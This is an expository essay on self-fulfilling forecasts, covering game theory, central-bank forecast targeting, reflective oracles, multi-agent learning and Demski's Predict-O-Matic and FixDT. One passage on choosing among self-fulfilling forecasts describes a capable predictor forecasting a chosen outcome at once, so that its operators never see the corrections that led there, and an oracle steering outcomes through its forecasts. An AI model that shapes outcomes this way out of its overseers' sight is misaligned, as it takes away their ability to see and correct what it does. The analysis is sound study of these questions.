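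In another version, Anne gets 3 + p if she accepts and 2 + 3p if she declines. The only equilibrium is now p = 1/2, which gives her 3.5. If she could bind herself to accept, John would expect it and she would get 4, so an agent that optimises through the expectation would accept. Without a binding promise, Anne treats John's expectation as fixed when she chooses, and would decline as soon as he expected her to accept, because declining would then give her 5.

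Some equilibria depend on beliefs being exact. In a third example from De Marco and colleagues, one of Anne's actions always gives her a payoff of 1, and the other gives her a payoff equal to the probability she thinks John assigns to her taking it. Always taking the second action is an equilibrium, since its payoff is also 1 when she is sure that John is certain she will take it. But if Anne has the slightest doubt about his certainty and assumes the worst, the first action is better and this equilibrium disappears.

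The 1989 framework can't describe Kőszegi and Rabin's shopper, because it lets a player's payoff depend only on beliefs about other players' strategies, and the shopper's payoff depends on what she expects to do herself. It also limits these beliefs to the ones players hold before the game begins. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's version removes the second restriction, which can change what players do.

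In one example, Ann can keep $1 or trust Bob with it. If she trusts him, he can share, so that both get $2, or take $4 and leave her nothing. Bob feels guilty about disappointing her, so taking the money is worth 4 − 5β to him, where β is how likely he believes she thought he was to share. He shares if β is above 0.4. If Bob believed Ann was sure he would not share, he would take the money, and she would be right not to trust him. But if Ann does trust him, Bob can infer that she thought he was at least 50% likely to share, since otherwise she would have kept her dollar. He therefore shares, and Ann trusts him because she can predict this.

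### Evidence that expectations matter

Kőszegi and Rabin use their model to reinterpret the *endowment effect*, the finding that people randomly given an object value it more than people who are not. The usual explanation is that owners' reference point is what they have. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that it is what they expect to keep, and that this may explain why some researchers failed to find the effect. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler did not find it in a 2005 laboratory study, whose procedures may have stopped participants from expecting to keep what they were given. In a 2003 field experiment, John List found it among inexperienced collectors of sports cards, but the effect was much smaller and not statistically significant among experienced collectors, who may expect to trade away what they acquire.

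This evidence is indirect. Kőszegi and Rabin offered their explanation after the results were known, and experienced collectors differ from beginners in more than their expectations. An experiment that gave everyone the same object and randomly varied their chances of keeping it would better separate the two explanations.

Studies of working hours also give the model some support. Colin Camerer and colleagues, and later Henry Farber, found that New York taxi drivers who earned more early in the day tended to stop sooner, although they disagreed strongly about how common this was. A fixed daily income target would explain this behavior. But other studies found that stadium vendors were more likely to work on days when they could expect higher pay, and that bicycle messengers signed up for more shifts when an experiment raised their commission. A target that rises with expected pay fits all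 of these findings, because people then have a reason to stop early only when they earn more than they expected. Kőszegi and Rabin built their model partly to explain such results, so the fit is not an independent test.

A better-controlled experiment concerns other people's beliefs. Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi asked participants to roll a die in private and report the number. The pay rose with the number reported, except that a six paid nothing. About 17% would have reported a five if everyone had been honest, and 100% if everyone had maximised their pay. The experiment found that 35% reported a five and 25% a four. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2019), in *Psychological Game Theory*, explain such partial lies by a dislike of being thought a cheat, since a five looks more suspicious than a four.

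Uri Gneezy and colleagues later let an observer see the actual roll as well as the report. If people tell partial lies to appear honest, those lies should then disappear, because reporting a four no longer hides the lie. Partial lies did become less common, whereas a theory in which people care only about money predicts no change. The experiment therefore supports the idea that beliefs affect payoffs, but it does not show that people use their own expectations as targets.

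### Beliefs that people hold because they are pleasant

The shopper and the players in these games must have realistic expectations. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, drop this requirement. The people in their model enjoy looking forward to good outcomes, so optimism makes them happier now. But they act on their beliefs, so optimism leads them to make worse decisions. Brunnermeier and Parker assume that people's beliefs maximise their average happiness over time, counting both anticipation and what actually happens. People don't choose these beliefs consciously or know that they are biased.

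Suppose a bettor divides $1 between two teams at even odds, and his utility is the logarithm of the money he gets back. If he believes that the first team will win with probability p, his best bet is to put p dollars on it. The true probability is 60%, but the belief that maximises his average happiness is about 82%:

| | Believes 60% | Believes 82% |
|---|---|---|
| Utility he looks forward to | 0.020 | 0.228 |
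| True expected utility of his bet | 0.020 | −0.118 |
| Average of the two | 0.020 | 0.055 |

A small amount of optimism costs him very little, because the cost of a worse bet grows with the square of his error, while his pleasure grows in proportion to it. A forecaster paid for accuracy leaves a fixed point for the same reason. If q is the true probability, the slope of the bettor's total happiness in p is

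g′(p)(q − p) + g(p),

where g(p) is again his stake, the difference in utility between the first team winning and losing. The first term rewards accuracy, as it did for the forecaster. Her stake was multiplied by her influence on the event, but the bettor's counts in full even though he has no influence on the match, because he enjoys the belief itself.

The harm from bad decisions limits how far such beliefs depart from the truth. Brunnermeier and Parker also rule out believing in impossible events, so nobody can expect to win a lottery without a ticket. They show that an optimal set of beliefs exists if people's choices change continuously with their beliefs, but there may be more than one.

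In their market example, an investment has a 75% chance of doing well. In equilibrium, 78% of investors put the chance at 82% and buy it, while the other 22% put it at 38% and bet against it. Both groups are equally happy. Neither belief is a fixed point, because the true probability stays at 75% whatever the investors believe.

### Central banks that target their own forecasts

A central bank can use its own forecast as a target without ending up like the shop manager. Interest rates affect inflation only after a long delay, which is two years in Svensson's model in *Inflation Forecast Targeting* (1996). He shows that a bank with a 2% inflation target should therefore set the interest rate so that its own forecast of inflation two years ahead is 2%.

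A simplified version of his model, without random shocks, has two equations. The output gap is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds its normal level.

- Next year's output gap = 0.5 × this year's output gap − (interest rate − this year's inflation)
- Next year's inflation = this year's inflation + 0.5 × this year's output gap

Suppose inflation is 3% and output is at its normal level. If the bank sets the interest rate at 3%, its two-year inflation forecast is 3%. If it sets the rate at 5%, output falls to 2% below normal next year, and inflation falls to 2% the year after. Each extra percentage point on the interest rate lowers the forecast by half a point, so only a rate of 5% brings the forecast to 2%.

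The manager could choose any target by changing her forecast, but the bank's target stays at 2%, and the bank has to change the economy to bring its forecast there. Shocks during the two years may still push inflation off target. Svensson therefore argues that the public can monitor the bank more easily by its forecast than by inflation, because the bank has more control over the forecast. This works only if outsiders can check the forecast, since the bank could otherwise publish a flattering one.

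If the bank also wants to keep output stable, it should bring its forecast to 2% gradually. Woodford's *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy* names the Bank of England and the central banks of Sweden, Norway and New Zealand as users of inflation-forecast targeting.

### Reacting to other people's forecasts

A central bank might prefer to target private forecasts of inflation, since outsiders may know things that it doesn't. *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (Bernanke and Woodford, 1997) shows that if the bank targets these forecasts strictly, there is typically no equilibrium in which people's expectations are correct.

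Suppose inflation will be s − 0.5i, where i is the interest rate a central bank sets and s is either 3% or 5%. Private forecasters know s, but the bank sees only their forecast. To bring inflation to 2%, the bank must set a rate of 2% if s is 3% and 6% if s is 5%. But if its policy works, the forecasters predict 2% in both cases, so the bank can't tell which rate to set.

The bank could accept a small miss and set i = k(F − 2), where F is the private forecast in per cent. With k = 100 and s = 5, the forecast is 2.06%, very close to the target. But if the bank misread the forecast by 0.1 percentage points, it would change the interest rate by 10 points.

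Less strict rules can allow many equilibria. Suppose inflation tends to match what the public expects, but falls by half a point for each point by which the interest rate exceeds expected inflation. If the public expects F, inflation is then F − 0.5(i − F). Let the bank set i = 2 + φ(F − 2), so that φ measures how strongly it reacts to the public's forecast. The reaction map is

f(F) = 2 + (1.5 − 0.5φ)(F − 2).

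The intended equilibrium, 2%, is always a fixed point. Whether people reach it by repeatedly changing their forecast to the latest inflation rate depends on φ:

| φ | Slope of f | Forecasts starting at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 4.5%, 5.1%, 5.9%, moving away from 2% |
| 1 | 1 | 4% every time |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 3.5%, 3.1%, 2.8%, approaching 2% |

If φ is exactly 1, every forecast is self-fulfilling, as it was for the shop manager. If φ is below 1, the interest rate rises less than expected inflation does, so borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms and inflation moves further from 2%. If φ is above 1, people's forecasts converge to 2% as long as they adjust them gradually enough. If φ is above 5, full corrections overshoot by ever larger amounts, but smaller ones prevent this, as they did in the beach example.

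Even a sensible rule may work only from some starting points. Suppose φ is 1.5 but the bank can't set an interest rate below zero. The rate is at this limit whenever the public expects inflation of about 0.67% or less, and the reaction map in that range is f(F) = 1.5F. This creates a second fixed point at 0%, which is repelling. If the public starts by expecting 0.5%, its forecasts rise to 0.75%, 1.06% and eventually 2%. If it starts by expecting −0.5%, they fall to −0.75%, −1.1% and lower still.

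Bernanke and Woodford conclude that private forecasts may contain useful information, but a central bank must ultimately rely on its own model of the economy. Svensson likewise recommends that the bank target its own forecast, based on its view of how interest rates affect inflation. In the example with the unknown s, the bank would have to estimate s directly, because private forecasts no longer depend on s when the policy succeeds.

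## Can an agent hold probabilities about its own choices without contradiction?

In Death in Damascus, a man forecasts his own choice and also reacts to that forecast. Suppose that survival has a utility of 10 for him, death has a utility of 0, and fleeing to Aleppo reduces his utility by 1. He is certain that Death's appointment book lists the city where he will be. If he gives probability p to staying in Damascus, he must therefore give probability p to the book listing Damascus.

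Causal decision theory has several formulations. In David Lewis's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, the expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × u(K and A).

Each K is a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend on what he does now. The man needs only two, because the book names either Damascus or Aleppo:

- If he stays, he survives if the book names Aleppo, so staying is worth 10(1 − p).
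- If he flees, he survives if the book names Damascus, so fleeing is worth 10p − 1.

If he is 90% sure that he will stay, staying is worth 1 and fleeing is worth 8, so he should flee. If he is 10% sure, staying is worth 9 and fleeing is worth 0, so he should stay. If p is his probability of staying, the two acts are equally good when 10 − 10p = 10p − 1, which gives p = 0.55 and a value of 4.5 for each. As in the lockdown example, the best response switches abruptly at a threshold, and the only forecast consistent with the choice it leads to is the threshold itself.

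*Evidential decision theory* avoids the problem by using the probability of K given that the agent does A. The book is certain to name Damascus if the man stays and Aleppo if he flees, so staying is worth 0 and fleeing is worth −1. Neither value depends on p, so he can be certain that he will stay and still choose to stay. Causal decision theorists object that an act can be a sign of a good outcome without helping to cause it. Even after deciding to stay, the man would believe that fleeing would save his life.

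### Choices that still look best once made

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that agents should make *ratifiable* choices. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best to the agent after deciding on it. Neither of the man's options is ratifiable. Once he has decided to stay, he values fleeing more (9 versus 0), and once he has decided to flee, he values staying more (10 versus −1).

*Decisions in Dynamic Settings* discusses a rule that discards unratifiable acts and picks whichever remaining act has the highest expected utility at the last moment for deliberation. The rule works when several acts are ratifiable, as they would be if the book named the city where the man would be safe. In the Damascus case no act is ratifiable, so the rule can't pick one, although William Harper showed how to extend it to such cases.

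Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a gradual process, in which the agent leans towards whichever act looks better, updates his beliefs and evaluates the acts again. Suppose that in each round the man raises p by one hundredth of the amount by which staying beats fleeing. His new probability is then

p + 0.01 × (11 − 20p) = 0.8p + 0.11.

If he starts at 90%, he moves to 83%, 77.4% and 72.9%, and eventually settles at 55%. If his steps were too large, he would keep overshooting, as the city did with its beach forecasts.

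In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) builds a theory of choice on this kind of deliberation. He starts from the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. At 55%, the man has no reason to prefer either city, so he has nothing to regret yet. Arntzenius also shows that standard game theory follows from his theory under certain conditions.

But as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out, Skyrms's model can end with only a belief about what one will do, and no mechanism that turns the belief into a decision. The man still has to leave or stay. Once he does, he knows which city he is in, p becomes 0 or 1, and the other city looks better by 9 or 11. Plommer (2015) raises a different objection in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, arguing that in many similar cases the proposal to end deliberation in a "mixed" decision relies on an incorrect calculation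 of expected utility.

The value of 4.5 is also mistaken if the book is fully reliable. The man dies wherever he goes, so if he stays 55% of the time, his average outcome is −0.45. The online article *Death in Damascus* describes a bet that exploits such mistakes. Someone offers the man a $1 ticket that pays $11 if he survives. If he gives himself an even chance of survival while he is choosing, the ticket seems to be worth $5.50, so he buys it. Once he has chosen a city, he knows the ticket is worthless and sells it back for a cent.

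Now suppose he can pay a small fee to let a coin choose the city, and Death cannot predict the coin. The toss is worth 4.5 minus the fee, whatever p is. But by his current beliefs the better-looking city is always worth at least 4.5, so he never pays, even though the coin would raise his chance of survival from zero to one half. In *Dicing with death*, Schwarz objects that this reasoning ignores how beliefs change during deliberation. A man who has almost decided to stay does value staying less than the coin, but he values fleeing at almost 9, so he still has no reason to toss the coin.

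### Why an agent cannot simply simulate itself

The coin helps because Death can then know only the man's probabilities, not his act. In research on *reflective oracles*, the predictor has this limit by design.

Suppose Death is a program that predicts the man by running his program, and the man's program predicts Death by running Death's. Each run starts another run inside it, so neither program ever finishes. A program that tries to simulate itself exactly has the same problem, because it must also simulate its own simulation. If it could finish, it could do the opposite of what the simulation showed, which would make the simulation wrong.

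*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) notes that a halting oracle does not solve the problem. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether an ordinary program will ever finish. A program with such an oracle can predict ordinary programs, but it can't in general predict other programs that use the oracle.

Their solution is an oracle that answers questions about probabilities and sometimes answers at random. A question consists of a program M, which always finishes and outputs 0 or 1, and a fraction p. It asks whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. M may itself consult the oracle. The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every question:

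- If M outputs 1 with a probability above p, the oracle answers yes.
- If M outputs 1 with a probability below p, the oracle answers no.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. Separate calls give independent answers, even to the same question.

Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite of the answer. It outputs 1 exactly when the oracle answers no, so if the oracle answers yes with probability x, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

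- If x is below 1/2, then 1 − x is above 1/2, so the oracle must always answer yes. But then x would be 1.
- If x is above 1/2, then 1 − x is below 1/2, so the oracle must always answer no. But then x would be 0.
- If x is 1/2, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle is free to answer at random.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this question with a fair coin toss. If the program asked about 70% instead of 50%, the oracle would have to answer yes 30% of the time.

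Asking more questions would not let the program make the oracle wrong. Each question could halve the range of possible probabilities, so ten would narrow the program's own probability to within about 0.1 percentage points. But no number of questions can confirm that the probability is exactly 1/2, because the oracle's answer at that point is random.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

The contrary program is only one of infinitely many, and the oracle must answer questions about all of them consistently. To show that this is possible, Fallenstein and colleagues start with a guess at two lists of numbers. One gives the chance that the oracle answers yes to each question, and the other gives the chance that each program outputs 1. They then define a rule for correcting the lists:

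- For a question about M and p, the corrected chance of a yes is 1 if the list puts M's probability above p, and 0 if it puts it below p. If the two are equal, any number from 0 to 1 is acceptable.
- For a program, the corrected chance of outputting 1 comes from looking one step ahead. If the next step is a coin toss, it is the average of the chances after heads and after tails. If the next step is a call to the oracle, it is the average of the chances after a yes and after a no, weighted by the listed chance of each answer.

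A pair of lists describes a reflective oracle if it is one of its own acceptable corrections. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such a pair exists, because each pair's acceptable corrections form a convex set and the map from pairs to their acceptable corrections has a closed graph.

The proof does not show how to find the oracle, but Fallenstein and colleagues give a construction for some finite sets of questions. It applies to n questions whose programs call the oracle only about one another, at most B times each. Any Nash equilibrium of a certain game with n(2B + 1) players then gives the answers. For the contrary program, the game has three players.

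### From predictions to decisions

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 1 and 0. Scale its utilities to lie between 0 and 1, and let u(1) and u(0) be the expected utilities of the actions. Fallenstein and colleagues define a program E that outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2.

The probability that the program E outputs 1 is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, then takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. It always picks a best action, and the oracle can randomise only if the two actions are equally good. The agent never has to simulate any agent, so it avoids an endless loop of simulations.

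Suppose that the man in Damascus decides this way and that Death fills in the book by running the man's program once. Let x be the probability that the oracle tells him to stay. E then outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + (11 − 20x)/22. If x were below 0.55, this probability would be above 1/2, so the oracle would always have to say "stay" and x would be 1. If x were above 0.55, the oracle would always have to say "flee" and x would be 0. Only x = 0.55 is consistent, and deliberation settled on the same value.

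The oracle's random answer also makes the man choose each city with the probability he assigns to it. Death's run and the man's decision use separate calls to the oracle, so they may differ. The book names the right city only 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), and the man's average outcome really is 4.5. He can hold an accurate probability about his own choice because nobody, including Death, can predict the choice itself.

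Fallenstein and colleagues prove that when several agents choose in this way, their choices form a Nash equilibrium. The agents don't need a list of players, because each treats the others as ordinary parts of its environment. For example, if Death were an agent that wanted to find the man, the man would stay with probability 50% and the book would name Damascus with probability 55%, and neither the man nor Death could do better by changing strategy alone.

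Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it. Suppose Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson can each go to Dover or Canterbury, and both care only about meeting. Under one oracle, both go to Dover. Under another, both go to Canterbury. Under a third, each goes to a random station, so they meet half the time. All three oracles satisfy the two defining conditions, so the choice of oracle determines which equilibrium the agents play. If Holmes consulted the Dover oracle and Watson the Canterbury one, they would never meet, even though each oracle is consistent on its own.

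### Learning what other agents will do

Agents often have to learn how others behave. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game indefinitely, update their beliefs by Bayes's rule and respond optimally to those beliefs. They proved that the players' behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium if each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

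This condition is hard to meet because the other agents are learning too. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, learns by weighing all computable environments. AIXI is not itself computable, so its hypotheses do not include an environment that contains a second AIXI. Adding that environment would change what each agent does, which would create yet another environment to add. A class of strategies has a grain of truth only if it already contains the best responses to beliefs about the class.

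Before reflective oracles, researchers knew only small classes of strategies in which players' beliefs about each other could be consistent. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the game is repeated, and each player believes the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and then always defect. The best response has the same form, so the beliefs are consistent. If the class also includes "copy the other player's last move", the best response may fall outside it, and consistency is no longer guaranteed.

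*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses the class of everything that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. This class contains every computable strategy and the optimal strategies of Bayesian agents whose hypotheses span the class. Some programs never finish, so the oracle has to fill in missing probabilities. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may assign any probability from 0.3 to 0.5 to the program outputting 1.

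No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, a contrary program could use it to compute the oracle's answer to a question about the contrary program itself, and then do the opposite with certainty. But Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning that a computer can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right answer, though nobody can tell how close the current guess is.

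Their method builds the oracle in stages. At stage k, the computer considers answers to the first k questions, with probabilities rounded to multiples of 2^(−k). It runs the programs in those questions for k steps to check the answers for consistency. If it cannot extend the answers, it goes back to an earlier stage. Each stage has only finitely many possibilities, so the computer eventually stops revising it.

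Even with a grain of truth, agents may not learn to act well if they don't know what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues give an example in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The matching player keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while the other always plays heads and wins only a third of the time. Each could do much better, but neither experiments because each starts out almost certain that leaving its routine would mean zero reward forever.

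*Thompson sampling* solves this by forcing agents to explore. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how probable it considers each, acts as if that hypothesis were true for a while, then picks again. Leike and colleagues show that if all agents do this, then in any computable environment the probability that each is playing an almost optimal response approaches 1. The agents may still have wrong beliefs about situations that never arise. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the proofs of the multi-agent results.

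*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) found that the 2016 paper did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. It proves one for players who know the game and can see each other's moves. In the coin-matching game, such players who care mostly about immediate rewards end up choosing heads and tails about equally often.

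This seems to contradict a result by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, who showed that players fail to learn to predict each other if small random amounts are added to their rewards. A rational player randomises only between exactly equal options, and the random amounts make exact ties almost impossible. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class does not allow arbitrary real-valued additions. The oracle can also make the two options exactly equal by adjusting how it treats programs that never finish. The convergence therefore depends on an exact balance that would be hard to maintain in a physical system.

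Wyeth and colleagues give a more complete proof that limit-computable agents using Thompson sampling converge in unknown games. All these results assume that the agents consult the same oracle. They find this assumption hard to justify for people in general, but suggest that it might be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind.

### Agents that predict themselves as part of the world

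These agents treat their own strategy as separate from the environment they are learning about. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead studies agents whose hypotheses each describe a whole universe, including the agent itself. Such an agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so its actions can be evidence about what similar agents will do.

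Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator 0. If the agent assigns probability r to its copy making the same choice, it expects 3r from cooperating and 5 − 4r from defecting, so it cooperates if r is above 5/7, or about 71%. A causal decision theorist would defect, because its choice has no effect on the copy's. The embedded agent reasons like an evidential decision theorist, and in the Damascus case it would stay in the city and die.

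Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents should expect others to resemble them. Their agents give more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs. Causal and evidential decision theorists still disagree about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose.

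Meulemans and colleagues introduce a new oracle, the *reflective universal inductor*, to let such agents predict one another. It answers questions about a single predictor, which averages over all programs of a certain kind that can consult the oracle. An agent can ask whether, given any history of actions and observations written in binary, the predictor gives the next digit a probability greater than p. Unlike a reflective oracle, it doesn't need arbitrary probabilities for programs that never finish. But all agents must start with the same beliefs. Each program can also consult the oracle only a limited number of times per digit of output, so agents can't plan over an infinite future. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists, but they don't know whether it is unique for given starting beliefs.

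They also prove convergence for both kinds of oracle. With a reflective oracle, the agents can plan over an infinite future, while with the new one they must plan further ahead and more precisely as time passes. In either case, each agent's behaviour eventually becomes almost optimal by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions relate to other agents' actions. This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, because those beliefs may be wrong about actions the agent never takes.

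An agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and relies on forecasts of its own behaviour after that, may never reach even this standard. Suppose the agent can take a reward of 1 or enter a room where one door leads to a reward of 10 and the other to nothing. It plans one step ahead and is 95% sure that it would choose the wrong door. Entering then seems to be worth only 0.5, so it takes the 1. Inside the room, it would have seen which door was better and chosen correctly, but because it never enters, it never corrects its forecast.

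## When several forecasts would each come true, how should one be picked?

A founder asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. In this example from Heitzig, the chance of success after forecast p is

f(p) = p − (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(75p + 25)/36.

Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true. The fixed points at 10% and 90% are attracting, and the one at 80% is repelling. If the oracle refuses to answer, the chance of success is 40%. An honest oracle could announce any of the three forecasts. The choice could depend on the score, the starting point or the founder's interests, or the oracle could decline to pick.

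### Letting the score pick

At a fixed point p, a forecaster's expected payment is G(p), the convex curve that defines her scoring rule. Under any strictly proper rule, this curve is strictly convex, so between two points it lies below the higher of its ends. The best-paid fixed point is therefore either the lowest or the highest one.

Under the quadratic rule, forecasts of 10% and 90% both score 0.91, while 80% scores 0.84. A small change in how people react would break the tie. If the highest fixed point were 92%, it would score 0.926, and an oracle that maximised its score would help the start-up succeed. If it were 88%, it would score 0.894, so the oracle would forecast 10% and help the start-up fail. The scoring rule can also break the tie. The exponential rule, which always gives a higher score if the event happens, favours 90%. Designers who choose a rule for its accuracy may therefore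 influence outcomes unintentionally.

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is about this kind of problem. A company builds a machine that learns to predict anything by reducing its prediction error, and the characters disagree about what it will do:

- An intern points out that several predictions may each come true if the machine makes them, so the machine will have to choose between them somehow.
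- A mathematician replies that the machine only adjusts its predictions towards what has happened. It might settle on a self-fulfilling prophecy, but it might also go in circles or wander forever.
- An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, whose traders can profit by causing events that nobody else expects.
- An engineer suggests that the machine might even end up maximising prediction error.

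Demski did not intend any of the characters to be entirely right. The intern is right that several predictions can be self-fulfilling, but the machine will favour the most predictable one only if its developers reinforce or select whatever scores best. The mathematician correctly describes training that treats each outcome as given, including how it goes in circles when corrections overshoot.

The economist's worry is also sound if traders can influence events. Suppose a market pays each trader the amount by which she improves the forecast's logarithmic score. If the market forecast is a 5% chance that a bank will fail, a trader who raises this to 99% and then brings the bank down earns ln(0.99/0.05), or about 3. If the forecast had already been 90%, she would earn only about 0.1. She therefore gains most by causing events that were forecast to be unlikely. Hudson's competing forecasters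 have a weaker version of this incentive when one knows more than the other.

The theory gives the engineer less support. A single forecaster who is paid for accuracy gains by making events more predictable. Forecasters have an incentive to create surprises when their payment depends on doing better than someone else.

### Letting the starting point pick

If the oracle corrects its forecast repeatedly, as it would under training with a stop-gradient, the result depends on where it starts. Starting from 40%, its forecasts fall to 30.8%, 22.7%, 17.0% and 13.6%, approaching 10%. It ends at 10% from any start below 80% and at 90% from any start above 80%. The final forecast is honest, and nothing has rewarded the oracle for preferring it.

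The result is still arbitrary. For the same founder and product, a first guess of 79% leads to probable failure and a first guess of 81% to probable success. If developers chose the first guess at random between 0% and 100%, it would lead to probable failure in 80% of cases. In practice, the first guess would probably come from past data. If earlier founders had no oracle and 40% of them succeeded, the oracle would start at 40%, and its corrections would then lower the success rate to 10%.

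Anyone who can influence the first guess, for example by selecting the data on which training begins, can choose the outcome without changing the scoring rule. A capable predictor might also learn to anticipate how people will react to its later corrections. It could then forecast 10% immediately, and its operators would never see the series of falling forecasts that would otherwise have led there.

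### Choosing the forecast with the best result

An oracle serving the founder could announce 90%, the honest forecast that gives her the best chance. Demski's essay *FixDT* generalizes this idea into a theory of decisions, which Scott Garrabrant named fixed-point decision theory.

The essay begins with magic that works only for people who believe in it, like the wall in *Harry Potter* that leads to a hidden railway platform. An agent that starts with ordinary probabilities either happens to believe it can pass through the wall or never gets through. Demski's agent instead starts with a map b from probability distributions to probability distributions. For each distribution p that the agent might adopt, b(p) is what it thinks would then be true. The agent chooses p under two constraints:

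- The *epistemic constraint* requires p to be a fixed point, so that b(p) = p.
- The *instrumental constraint* requires p to have the highest expected utility of all the fixed points.

If the agent thinks its beliefs have no influence, b has the same value for every p, and the agent has nothing to choose. Demski requires b to be continuous so that a fixed point always exists. Because b describes only the agent's picture of the world, it can be continuous even if the world reacts with a jump, as the authorities did at their lockdown threshold. Demski interprets continuity as a limit on how exactly the agent can know itself.

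An agent can take a weighted average of several such maps. Ordinary hypotheses only compete, but hypotheses represented by these maps can also combine. Suppose one hypothesis is only that the start-up has a 70% chance of winning a big customer, and another is only that it will succeed if and only if it wins that customer. The first adjusts any forecast to give the start-up a 70% chance of winning the customer, and the second removes the cases in which one event happens without the other. If the agent gives some probability to both events happening and some to neither happening, the average has only one fixed point, whatever the weights. At that fixed point, each event has a 70% chance and the two always occur together.

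An agent normally settles on its probabilities and then decides what to do. Demski removes the second step by connecting the probabilities directly to the agent's body. Suppose a robot's motor turns on whenever the robot assigns more than 50% probability to the motor turning on. Then "the motor will turn on" and "the motor will stay off" are both self-fulfilling beliefs, and the robot acts by choosing one of them.

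Such an agent doesn't need a list of possible actions, because an action is any part of the world that responds to its probabilities. A general whose troops go where he expects is in the same position as a typist whose fingers type what she expects. Two agents could cooperate this way if each believes that the other's probability of cooperating is tied to its own, because each can then choose a fixed point at which both probably cooperate.

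### What such an agent can learn

The robot still has to find out what its beliefs control, and Demski doubts that it can. The robot observes only whether the motor turned on, never the true probability f(p). It could give more weight to hypotheses that pulled its forecast towards what then happened. But at a fixed point of f, the true hypothesis doesn't pull the forecast in either direction, so it gains no weight.

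The oracle can therefore keep giving weight to a false hypothesis forever. Suppose it gives most of its weight to the start-up's true map and the rest to a mistaken hypothesis, under which the chance of success is always halfway between the forecast and 10%. At a forecast of 85%, the chance is less than half a percentage point above the forecast under the true map and 37.5 points below it under the mistaken hypothesis. A weight of 1.3% on the mistaken hypothesis is enough to eliminate the fixed points at 80% and 90%, so the oracle has to announce 10%. Both hypotheses correctly predict that start-ups will succeed 10% of the time after that forecast, so the oracle never receives evidence against the mistaken one.

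The same gap let the forecaster in the hospital example make a false claim that nobody tested. Demski thinks Caspar Oesterheld's work on decision markets may offer the best remedy for untested claims about actions, but has no specific proposal for combining it with *FixDT*.

Demski is more hopeful about attracting fixed points. When the forecast is near an attracting fixed point, the true probability is even nearer, so hypotheses that pull the forecast towards that point gain weight. Near a repelling fixed point, such hypotheses lose weight. If 80% is a repelling fixed point, the true chance might be 78.8% when the oracle announces 79%. A hypothesis that pulls the forecast up to 80% then loses credit on average, although 80% would have come true if announced. An agent may therefore learn to reach a terrible fixed point because it attracts, and never learn to reach a wonderful one that repels.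 Demski offers these arguments as reasons for pessimism, not as a proof that learning is impossible.

Designers could influence which forecast the robot settles on by choosing how its motor responds. If the motor turns on with exactly the probability that the robot assigns to it, every probability is a fixed point but none is attracting. If the wiring pushes probabilities away from 50%, so that a belief of 60% turns the motor on 70% of the time, 0% and 100% become attracting. If the wiring pulls every probability towards 50%, the robot can only learn to behave at random.

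The wiring could also shift the probabilities towards whichever action is better, so that only the best actions are fixed points. But it would then have to compute which action is better, and Demski objects that it might as well make the whole decision, as in ordinary decision theory.

### Biasing beliefs towards success

*Active inference*, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, also treats actions as predictions that an agent makes true. It adds a bias towards success, in that the agent predicts the outcomes it wants.

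Demski applies this bias to a fictional news network that forecasts bank runs. The network reports honestly, and if several forecasts would be accurate, it picks the one with the fewest runs. But there are always about 5% more runs than it forecasts. If it forecasts 20 runs one week, there are 21. If it forecasts 21 the next week, there are about 22, and if it keeps forecasting the previous week's number, runs double in about 14 weeks. If runs always exceed the forecast by exactly 5%, the only self-consistent forecast is zero runs, and this fixed point is repelling.

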